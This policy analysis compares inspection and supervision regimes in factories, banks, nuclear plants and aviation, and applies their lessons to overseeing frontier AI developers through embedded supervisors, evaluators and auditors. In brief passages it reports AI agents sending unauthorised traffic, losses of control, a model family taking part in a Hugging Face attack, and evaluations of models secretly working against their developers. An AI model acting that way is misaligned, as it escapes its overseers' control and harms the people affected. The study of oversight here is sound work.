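| Study | What changed | Did the regulator's style change? | Did misconduct or harm fall? |
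|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat factories (Duflo and colleagues) | Inspections roughly doubled at 480 of 960 plants | No; officials still punished only the worst polluters | Slightly, mostly at plants just above the limit |
| Gulf platforms (Muehlenbachs and colleagues) | Weather added inspectors to some teams | Yes; sanctions became more frequent and more severe | Accidents may have fallen, but the fall could be chance |
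| Savings institutions (Kandrac and Schlusche) | A supervisor lost most of its staff, then 250 people came for six weeks | Officials closed insolvent thrifts more slowly; other sanctions not compared | Risk-taking and failures rose; the extra risk-taking stopped after help came |
| California workplaces (Levine and colleagues) | 409 workplaces had a random inspection | Not compared | Injuries fell 9% and compensation costs 26% |

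The most instructive comparison is between the California and Gujarat studies. Both sent inspectors to randomly chosen sites, but the inspections led to a useful improvement in California and very little in Gujarat. The results are in different units, so part of the difference may come from what the researchers measured. But the Gujarat plants already had the equipment, and their managers knew from experience that an ordinary violation brought a letter at worst, so an inspector had nothing new to tell them and no serious penalty to threaten. A California employer might learn about a hazard from the visit and could correct it once, without paying to keep a machine running every day.

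Extra staff also seem to matter more where a regulator has almost none. The thrifts changed quickly when the number of field agents fell to two, and the damage was expensive. But a low starting level of oversight cannot be the whole explanation, because half the plants in Gujarat had less than one inspection a year and random visits still achieved little there.

Only the Gulf study tests directly whether more inspectors make a regulator harsher. It found that they do, but the extra inspectors joined existing visits instead of making their own. In Gujarat, additional visits gave officials more information but didn't change how they acted on it, because people other than the inspectors decided on penalties, and their habits and the law stayed the same. A government that wants a firmer regulator would get more from its money by sending a second inspector on each visit, or by hiring staff to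 pursue cases, than by increasing the number of visits.

### What could carry over to software

The findings that depend on counting visible harm are the hardest to transfer to AI. Inspectors can measure smoke with a probe and count injuries, but a skipped safety test leaves no such trace, and neither does a dangerous model ability that nobody has tried to use. Cal/OSHA's 9% figure concerns hazards such as machinery, ladders and chemicals, and there is no reason to expect a similar figure for AI companies.

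The thrifts are a closer match to AI oversight, because a reckless loan can look healthy for a year or more, and an examiner finds the problem by reading files and asking how the lender decided. Someone checking an AI developer's safety tests would do similar work. The thrifts took on extra risk within about two years of losing their supervisors. A small AI body could lose its expertise just as suddenly, because a handful of specialists may hold most of it. But thrift examiners had standard accounts and could compare hundreds of institutions, and insolvency eventually revealed their mistakes. No equivalent accounts yet exist for the safety of AI models.

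Sending two people has the same benefit whatever they are inspecting. An official who hopes to work for a developer one day is in much the same position as the Gulf inspector who was negotiating for a job, and a colleague in the room makes it harder to go easy on the company. With five frontier developers, an oversight body could send pairs every time. But it would not have the offshore inspectors' list of possible violations, or safety devices that either trip at the right setting or don't. Without an agreed standard for an adequate safety test, two examiners may disagree.

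In Gujarat, the Board judged each plant's pollution for a whole year from a couple of samples that took about half an hour each, so it missed most of what the plants released. The researchers suggest instruments that send readings to the regulator continuously. The closest equivalent for AI would be automatic records of what a developer's agents do during testing. An official who attended a one-day demonstration would probably have seen none of the losses of control that OpenAI reported to California.

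Regulators would need rules that let them act on continuous records. Gujarat's limits refer to samples that an inspector takes in person, and the researchers were unsure whether the Board could punish a plant based on a machine's readings. Under California's SB 53, a log of an agent misbehaving would matter mainly if it showed one of the few violations that the law penalises. Otherwise officials, like the Board, would know much more about violations but have no practical way to punish them.

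Targeting would also work differently for an AI regulator. The Board's officials did three times better than chance because they had some idea which of many plants were dirtiest. A regulator of five developers can visit all of them, so it has to choose which models, updates and questions to examine, with no history of past faults to guide it. It might begin with a few random checks to learn, even though random checks did little to reduce pollution in Gujarat.

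An AI regulator could use the method of these studies as well as their results, by randomly choosing which model releases get a second examiner and counting the faults each team finds. After 40 or 50 releases, officials would have a rough idea of whether larger teams find more faults. They would learn almost nothing about whether larger teams prevent disasters, since 2,008 inspections of oil platforms were too few to answer that question.

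## Supervisors assigned to a few large firms: banks, nuclear plants and proposals for AI

Governments oversee the largest banks and nuclear power plants by assigning the same officials to one firm for years and giving them the right to ask it almost anything. This is closer oversight than a few inspections a year, between which inspectors rely on the firm's records. Several writers have proposed the same arrangement for frontier AI developers. Banking and nuclear power therefore offer the best evidence on what a high staffing ratio achieves and whether officials who spend years with one company are lenient toward it.

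### Inside a large bank

In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest banking groups, according to Michael Bennett, whose essay proposes similar supervision for AI. That is 120 to 160 people in total, not counting specialists who worked on several banks at once.

Team members spend most of their time reading. The bank sends them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on its business lines, risk management and internal controls, many of which it also produces for its own managers. They also meet regularly with people at the bank, from board members to product specialists. A typical question is "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Each year the team plans a few deeper examinations. It usually checks first whether the bank has a sound process for identifying and managing its risks, and goes through the underlying data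 only if the subject is especially important or the bank's account looks incomplete.

When supervisors find a fault, they normally tell only the bank. They start with a written finding called a "matter requiring attention", or "requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. If the bank doesn't fix the problem, supervisors can lower its confidential rating, which may limit its freedom to expand, and then ask it to sign an informal agreement. After that come formal written agreements and cease-and-desist orders, which the Fed normally publishes. If a bank's capital falls too low, the law requires officials to act. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that bank supervisors use the lower steps a thousand times for every use of the highest one, though it means this as a figure of speech.

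Confidentiality makes bankers more willing to talk and keeps a minor finding from starting a run on the bank. But other banks can't take warning from a private finding the way other paper mills did from one public fine, and outsiders can't tell whether a supervisor is patient for good reasons or weak.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s. Each operating site has at least two of these resident inspectors, who have an office at the plant. Bennett counts 54 plants, so the NRC needs at least 108 resident inspectors.

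Resident inspectors walk through the plant, read the control room's logs, watch tests and repairs, and sit in on the operator's meetings. If something goes wrong, they are usually the first officials to know. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices join them to examine areas such as fire protection or the condition of pipes. The NRC grades findings by how much they matter for safety, from green to red, and a plant with worse grades gets more inspections and meetings with more senior officials. This threat resembles the one in Harrington's model, in which a bad record brings years of closer attention.

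The NRC limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one site, currently to seven years. It also recovers almost its whole budget from the industry. Each reactor's owner pays an annual fee of roughly $5 million, plus an hourly rate for work on its own plant. The money goes to the US Treasury and Congress decides how much the NRC can spend, so a company that dislikes an inspector's report can't respond by withholding payment. Similar fees are common in banking. They still give firms a reason to lobby for a smaller regulator and, when billed hourly, to complain about long inspections.

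Supervisors don't need a permanent desk at the firm they oversee. Bennett points out that on-site staffing suits nuclear plants because the dangers are in physical equipment, whereas bank supervisors can do nearly all their work remotely. One US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has tended to place staff in banks' offices, while British regulators generally haven't. In each system, particular people are responsible for one firm and keep receiving information about it.

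### Whether extra attention makes banks safer

Bank supervisors, like other inspectors, spend more time on risky firms, so in research presented in 2016, Hirtle and colleagues used the Fed's geography to compare banks that get more and less attention more fairly. Each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks supervises the banks in its own district and pays special attention to the largest ones. A bank of a given size might be among the top five in one district but rank much lower in another.

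The five largest banks in a Federal Reserve district received 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than banks of similar size outside the top five, according to the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016). *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) matched the two groups and found that the more heavily supervised banks held less risky loans, had less volatile results and were hurt less by industry downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less.

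The study found no downside to more supervision, which is striking because companies near the upgraded SEC offices cut their research spending. But it compares banks that had a good deal of supervision with banks that had somewhat more, so it can't show what happens when a regulator builds a team from nothing. Matching also removes only the differences that researchers can measure. A bank that dominates its region might be cautious for reasons unrelated to supervision, such as its standing with local businesses.

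Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, used the hours that Fed supervisors worked to estimate what an hour achieves and how officials allocate their time. They found that supervision had a significant effect on bank risk, with large economies of scale, meaning that a bank twice as large doesn't need twice as many hours for the same effect. They estimate that when the Fed moved staff time towards the largest banks after the 2008 financial crisis, risk rose on average across all banks because smaller ones received less attention.

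That may still have been the right decision. Suppose one large bank holds 90% of deposits, nine small ones share the rest, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a year. If moving staff to the large bank halves its risk but raises the risk at each small bank to 1.2%, the average risk across the ten banks rises to 1.13%. But the expected share of deposits in failing banks falls from 1% to 0.57%. These numbers are invented, and the study's estimates depend on assumptions about what supervisors were trying to achieve. But any regulator that takes people from other work to form dedicated teams has to choose between reducing risk at the largest firms and reducing it at the rest.

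Other research examines how strictly officials supervise, separately from how many of them there are. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) uses the fact that some American banks alternate between state examiners, who tend to be lenient, and stricter federal ones. It was close to chance which banks were on such a rotation when the 2008 crisis began. The paper links stricter supervision to earlier recognition of losses and quicker closures, which reduced the cost to the deposit insurance fund but also reduced lending. It also reports that bank closures almost never surprise supervisors, so by the time a bank fails, officials have usually found the problem and have only to decide when to act on it. Liberty Street Economics cites research by Delis and co-authors in which banks became less risky after public enforcement actions, which also suggests that it matters what supervisors do with their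 findings.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review seven weeks later.

Barr blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first, but he also criticised the Fed. Between 2016 and 2022, the Fed's supervisory headcount fell by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%, so the number of supervisors per dollar of assets fell by about 29%. That figure overstates the loss of capacity, because some of the asset growth was inflation and large banks need fewer supervisors per dollar of assets. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It outgrew the Fed's programme for regional banks, and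 a new team took over under the more demanding programme for large ones.

The shortage was only part of the problem. Supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks, but officials were still preparing an enforcement agreement. Barr attributed the delay partly to a policy change under the previous leadership, which followed a 2018 law easing the rules for all but the biggest banks. Staff told reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion. Under different instructions, the same staff might have acted months earlier.

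Barr had an interest in this explanation, since he was criticising his predecessors' approach and wanted stronger rules. A single failure is also weak evidence about supervision, because a prudent bank with good supervisors can collapse through bad luck. Liberty Street Economics (2016) used a model of supervision to argue that it is nearly impossible to judge supervisors from one bad outcome. The 31 findings are more informative than the collapse because they show what officials knew beforehand.

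Credit Suisse failed in the same month, also after years of warnings. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that FINMA, the Swiss regulator, had broad powers and used many of them, but never used the strongest. Afterwards, FINMA said its powers also needed strengthening.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

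The NRC had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse throughout. An NRC task force later found that one of the resident posts had been unfilled for part of the late 1990s, when the corrosion was probably under way. NRC managers also regarded the plant as a good performer and gave more attention to plants they considered worse. A second resident might have followed up the warning signs, which included rust and boric acid clogging air filters inside the reactor building.

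But inspectors knew about the filters, and nobody connected them with the lid. The task force put much of the blame on the NRC's failure to combine what its staff knew, including reports of similar leaks at other plants. Another resident inspector who saw the same filters and had the same good opinion of the company might also have missed the connection.

The NRC also had a chance to find the hole sooner. In autumn 2001, worried about cracked nozzles at reactors of this type, its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a planned refuelling stop in the spring, and the two sides agreed on mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision. Senior officials, not the residents, made that decision, relying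 on the company's assurances about the condition of the lid. In 2005 the NRC proposed fining FirstEnergy $5.45 million, the largest fine it had proposed up to then.

Davis-Besse supports the argument for more inspectors better than Silicon Valley Bank does, because positions were vacant when officials needed someone to investigate a puzzling sign. In both cases, though, the last chance to limit the damage depended on managers who hesitated to impose a burden on a firm before they had proof.

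### Capture, and whether larger teams make it worse

Staff who deal with one firm every day may come to see things as its managers do. Bennett distinguishes "material" capture, in which officials hope for a job or other reward, from "cultural" capture, in which they absorb the outlook of the people around them, particularly if those people have more money and status. Supervisors are more exposed to capture than ordinary inspectors because they have more discretion and confidentiality hides how they use it.

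The best-known description comes from the New York Fed, which oversaw many of the banks at the centre of the 2008 crisis. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. Beim interviewed staff and reported that they deferred to the banks, feared contradicting their bosses, and weakened their findings by seeking too much agreement before acting. One person told him that supervisors placed at a bank showed signs of capture within three weeks.

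Beim recommended hiring independent-minded experts and encouraging them to speak up. Carmen Segarra, a later recruit, joined the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs in 2011 and lost her job after seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest, and she had secretly recorded some of their meetings. The New York Fed said it had dismissed her because of her performance, and a court threw out her lawsuit without deciding who was right about the bank.

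Beim's report is useful testimony but weak evidence on numbers. He studied one institution just after a disaster and had no team that was less captured to compare it with. Several of the faults he described, such as deference to superiors and a need for consensus, can arise in any organisation, with or without a friendly bank.

Peter Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, collects the remedies that regulators have tried or considered:

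- moving supervisors to another firm at least every five years
- doing more of the work away from the firm's offices
- making supervisors wait several years before they can work for a firm they oversaw
- examining one subject across several firms at once
- giving more than one agency responsibility for the same firm
- having outsiders review the supervisors' work, and appointing someone to argue the opposite case

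US law already imposes a waiting period on senior bank examiners, but it lasts only one year. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still thought the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency could do more to prevent capture. No study cited here measures how well any of these remedies works, so the case for them rests mainly on common sense and experience.

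Most of these measures also reduce a team's expertise. If the officials who understand a bank best move on after five years, a team of 15 loses three people a year, and the other 12 can teach the newcomers. A team of two loses half its knowledge whenever one person leaves. Regulators with small teams are therefore likely to let people stay longer.

That is one reason to doubt that more staff per firm makes capture worse. Capture probably depends more on how long each official has stayed with a firm, and on how many colleagues would notice a change, than on team size. An inspector who works alone at a plant for seven years spends most of that time around the plant's employees. The offshore platform study found that a second inspector made sanctions tougher, and Hirtle and colleagues found that extra hours reduced risk. These results would be unlikely if more attention mainly made supervisors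 lenient. However, a large team has more meetings with the firm and more former members working there, and its managers may feel personally responsible for the firm's survival. No study discussed here both varies team size and measures capture directly, so the question is still open.

### The proposals for AI

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes starting with a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would then regularly report its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, interview employees at any level and sit in on internal meetings.

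Wills suggests that supervisors might at first do little more than spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, take away a licence. He sees the gentle start as an advantage because many of the worst risks are still speculative, and a government could build expertise without writing rigid rules too soon. The EU's AI Office already has several of these powers, but it uses them case by case and has no standing team for each company.

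Schuett and colleagues favour broad principles at first and expect rules to become more specific as good practice emerges. They suggest that developers submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to release. They want outside evaluators to help but think that regulators should eventually be able to judge a safety case themselves. They also suggest that it might make sense to place some regulators permanently in developers' offices.

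In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to large AI developers as organisations rather than to particular models or uses. This legal basis would suit supervisory teams, because a team assigned to a company could follow all of its work, including models it never intended to sell.

Bennett thinks this internal work is the main reason for continuous supervision. Developers concentrate their safety tests around the release of a new model, but the most serious dangers may come earlier, when a company uses its best models in its own research. The incidents of 2026 support his view. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An official who visited only before a release would probably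 have seen nothing. But OpenAI's own staff had full access and took two months, so outside supervisors who relied on them for information might have been just as slow.

He adds that such an expensive system is justified only if accidents are very costly and there are few firms to watch. He counts only three to six American companies at the frontier, fewer than the eight banks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would have similar access but would not be public officials. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that, unlike such evaluators, bank supervisors are not paid at the bank's discretion, have a known series of steps for escalating a concern, and can stop something at the end of those steps.

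### Objections to supervising AI developers this way

There is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model is safe. Bank supervisors can use estimates of how much a bank might lose on a bad day, and nuclear inspectors can use estimates of how often a reactor's core would be damaged. *Certified Safe*, which proposes that a regulator approve each model before release, says the main difficulties include writing a complete set of safety requirements and designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. Bennett thinks the lack of measures favours supervision, because supervisors can use judgement where rules would have no measure to refer to.

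He is right that supervisors could begin sooner than an approval agency could, but their judgements are easy to dispute without an agreed measure. Supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank had agreed measures of interest-rate risk and still felt they needed more proof. An official who thinks a developer has tested too little for biological risks would have much less to point to. As a partial answer, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose defining in advance what a review must cover and which unresolved questions must be settled before the developer takes its next major step. Officials could then at least show, as a matter of fact, that a company had moved on with the review unfinished.

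Pay is another difficulty. Wills hopes that the chance to serve the public and make real decisions will attract people whose pay a government can't match. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the annual pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million, about eight times the top of the range in the AI Office's 2025 job postings, and doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn that much. He therefore proposes a private body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under SEC supervision. All frontier developers would have to join, and the body would write rules and examine its members. A government agency could veto those rules and step in if the body failed to act.

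Thomas would pay for this with a charge on companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer provides much of the money. To limit capture, independent governors would outnumber industry ones on the board, and each new independent governor would need the support of both groups. Thomas's plan would solve the pay problem better than Wills's appeal to public spirit. But it gives the industry a say over who sits on the board, which is the influence the other remedies try to keep out, and Thomas relies on a strong government agency to correct it. That agency would grow out of CAISI (now CAISSI), so the government would still need to hire experts.

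Wills accepts that supervisors might also use their discretion arbitrarily, favour one company, or obstruct useful products. Companies might not know how to comply, and much of what happened would be secret. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can work, where the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials this discretion, and where supervision could achieve the goal. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The third is the least certain, because it depends on the missing measures and experts.

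In the United States, any federal supervisor would also be under political control, since, as Thomas notes, the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its discretion in its treatment of Anthropic, with little visible procedure. A standing team under the same political leaders could apply pressure more often and less visibly. A right of appeal and delayed publication of each finding would help, but neither would do much for a company that feared annoying officials whose approval it needed for its next release.

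Supervisors would also hold secrets that spies and rivals want, so Bennett suggests that they examine a model's internal workings at the developer's offices and never take a copy. He concedes that no team can read everything, so supervisors will depend on what a company's own staff select for them, and that people who want to hide something can talk in person. Companies that mislead a supervisor risk a much more intrusive investigation, which gives them some reason to be honest, provided officials have time for one.

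### How many people it would take

A body that copied the Fed's 2014 teams would need 15 to 20 people for each developer. It would also need staff shared across developers, since few teams could keep their own expert on biological weapons busy all year. The table assumes 40 shared staff, made up of 30 technical specialists and 10 lawyers who prepare cases. The last column keeps the same shared staff but follows the NRC's pattern of two resident inspectors per site.

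| Developers | Teams of 15 | Teams of 20 | Two residents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 115 | 140 | 50 |
| 8 | 160 | 200 | 56 |
| 10 | 190 | 240 | 60 |

The AI Office has 72 people in its compliance and safety units. If 40 of them were shared staff, the other 32 would allow about six for each of five developers, leaving nobody for the 25 or more smaller providers or for writing guidelines. The US federal testing centre, with perhaps 29 to 43 people, could barely fill the shared group. The UK's AI Security Institute, with perhaps 90 to 130, comes closest to the right size but has no supervisory powers. The think tank figure of 160 staff for the AI Office happens to equal 40 shared staff plus teams of 15 for eight developers.

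A staff of 140 would cost $49 million a year at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per employee. If half of them were engineers at Thomas's figure of $1 million each, the total would be nearly $95 million, or about $19 million for each of five developers. That is almost four times the annual fees for a nuclear reactor, but a frontier model already cost around $100 million to train in 2024. Fees on the industry could cover the cost, but it would be much harder to find 70 such engineers willing to leave the industry and stay out of it for a while after they finish.

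Even a full team would have to choose what to examine. Fifteen people who each spend 1,000 hours a year on a developer have 15,000 hours in total. If half of that goes to reading reports and attending meetings, the remaining 7,500 hours are enough for one examination at the 6,000 hours assumed in the earlier coverage example. But a developer might release a major model or update every couple of months. The team would know the company well enough to pick the release that worried it most, and that knowledge would be its main advantage over inspectors who rotate among firms.

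Two residents per developer would be far cheaper, and the AI Office could probably manage it with its present staff. But resident inspectors at a nuclear plant work from detailed technical rules and a licence that sets out how the plant must run. Two officials at an AI company would have neither, and would have to rely on their own judgement among hundreds of people who know more than they do. They would also be more vulnerable to capture than a team of 15. A regulator that starts with few staff might do better to place six or seven people at each of the two developers it worries about most than two at every developer. The other developers would then get less attention, as smaller banks did after 2008.

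Several governments may want teams at the same companies. If the EU, the United States and the UK each built a body of 140 people, they would need 420 people to supervise the same five developers. Some overlap is useful, because Wills lists a second agency among the remedies for capture, and a supervisor in Brussels has less reason than one in Washington to protect an American company. But all three would recruit from the same small group of specialists. Governments could reduce the competition for specialists by sharing technical examiners while keeping their own lawyers and powers to punish, if they trusted one another with the companies' secrets.

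## Private auditors as a substitute for public inspectors

A government that can't recruit enough examiners can let people outside government do some of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees carry out some safety approvals on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate hearing that the FAA would need about 10,000 more people and another $1.8 billion to do this work with its own staff.

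Private auditors also avoid the pay problem. An auditing firm can offer AI engineers market salaries, hire people of any nationality, and charge the company it audits.

Private auditors cannot take over all of the government's work. Officials still have to decide what an adequate audit covers and who is qualified to do one. They also have to repeat a sample of audits to check whether auditors report what they find. Only officials can fine a company or order it to withdraw a model.

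The Fed-style body sketched earlier, with 15 people at each of five developers and 40 shared staff, needs 115 people. If private auditors replaced the 75 people at the developers, repeating a fifth of the auditors' work would take 15 officials, assuming it takes as long the second time. With ten lawyers and perhaps five people to approve and discipline auditors, the government would need about 30 people instead of 115. This reduction depends on the auditors being honest.

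### Gujarat's auditors

Gujarat, the Indian state where doubling public inspections barely reduced pollution, also uses private auditors. Since 1996 the plants most likely to pollute have had to hire a firm approved by the Pollution Control Board to audit them each year. The auditor samples the plant's smoke and wastewater and reports to the Board. The plant chose the auditor, negotiated the fee, and could hire someone else the next year.

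Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board to test a different arrangement over two years. They chose 233 of 473 plants at random for the new rules, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules changed four things:

- A random draw decided which auditor went to which plant.
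- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover proper sampling.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated about a fifth of the readings, and the auditors did not know in advance which ones.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

The researchers also took their own readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. The auditors therefore reported at most about one in eight of the plants that broke the limit.

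Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully on the plants that had not hired them, so they were evidently able to take accurate readings under the old rules too.

The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. This fits the earlier finding that the Board punished only the worst polluters, since an honest report put those plants at the greatest risk of punishment. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the central pool or the repeat readings. In 2015 the Board adopted random assignment for audits across the state.

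Private auditors' honesty matters as much as how often they visit. In the earlier invented example, 36 public inspectors produced an expected penalty of €5 million, less than the €8 million a provider saved by not complying. Suppose private auditors visited all 12 providers every year and found 40% of faults, as the inspectors did, but reported only one in eight of those they found. The expected penalty would drop to €1.25 million (1 × 0.4 × 0.125 × 0.5 × €50 million). If they reported five in six, roughly the share that an 80% cut in false reports would have produced in Gujarat, it would be €8.3 million, just enough to make complying worthwhile.

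### Boeing's delegates

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing employees approved much of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. The FAA once appointed such delegates one by one, and they reported to its engineers. From 2009 Boeing ran the unit of delegates itself, so it chose, managed and paid the people who checked its designs. About 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing delegates and also had their own certification work. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans at first, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

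An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that FAA staff had not known all the details of MCAS, which Boeing had made more powerful during development. The panel thought the staff would probably have asked for a closer review if they had known. It recommended that the FAA check whether its Boeing office had enough experienced engineers.

A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that at least one delegate knew a cockpit alert did not work on most of the aircraft and had not told the FAA. The committee also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding delegates had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The inspector general concluded in 2021 that the arrangement did not make delegates independent enough.

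More overseers might have asked about MCAS sooner, but they would still have depended on Boeing's account of it. Accident rates fell for decades under delegation, so the crashes do not show that it always fails. In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes by keeping delegation but requiring the FAA to approve individual delegates and penalising manufacturers that put pressure on them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

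In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then signed the White House accord, which includes a commitment to independent auditors. Unlike Boeing's delegates, these evaluators work for other organisations and do not approve anything on a government's behalf.

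Anthropic moved first, giving six METR employees laptops, office space and internal tools like those its own risk teams use in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

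Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't make all its safety evidence public, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Middle-tier evaluators see less but can publish freely, while those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

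Anthropic chooses its own embedded evaluators. The first it named was the consultancy Accenture, which it will pay directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

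Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had promised no editorial control. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, but said it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

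OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of the company's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

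In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but thought the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo may describe what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

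METR, which is involved at both companies, takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but it does depend on free access. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of services that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model METR used belonged to the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

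Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them, according to CalMatters. This pressure exists even if no company makes threats, because an evaluator who loses access cannot do the job, while more polite rivals keep theirs.

METR has published criticism despite this pressure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and vague. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access. That is a good sign, but one published criticism doesn't show whether an evaluator softened others. Saurous's testimony also carries some weight because it is unfavourable to his employer.

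Size is a separate problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. His firm sells security services, but a simple calculation supports his claim. Six people each working 1,000 hours a year on one company have 6,000 hours, enough for a single examination in the earlier coverage example.

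### California's laws for auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that place auditors under oversight. One of them, SB 813, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). A company chooses one and pays it at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency can suspend or end an organisation's status for reasons such as a conflict of interest or a false statement.

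SB 813 does not require any company to have an audit. An audit can count as evidence if someone later sues over harm, though it doesn't settle the case. Each auditing organisation reports to the state once a year on its methods and funding, but it does not have to tell the state what it found at any company.

Earlier drafts would have given the state a larger role. In one, the Attorney General would have designated the auditors, and a developer with a certified model would have had a legal presumption in its favour if sued, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This presumption would have given companies a strong reason to buy an audit and a reason to look for a lenient auditor. A later draft created a state commission to write minimum safety standards, but legislators removed the commission in August. BSA, which represents software companies, welcomed the change but still considered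 the remaining scheme premature.

The second law, AB 1405, covers audits of whether AI systems comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, anyone selling such an audit must be registered with the same agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors may not look for a job with a client while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred auditors and clients from employing each other for a year before and after the audit.

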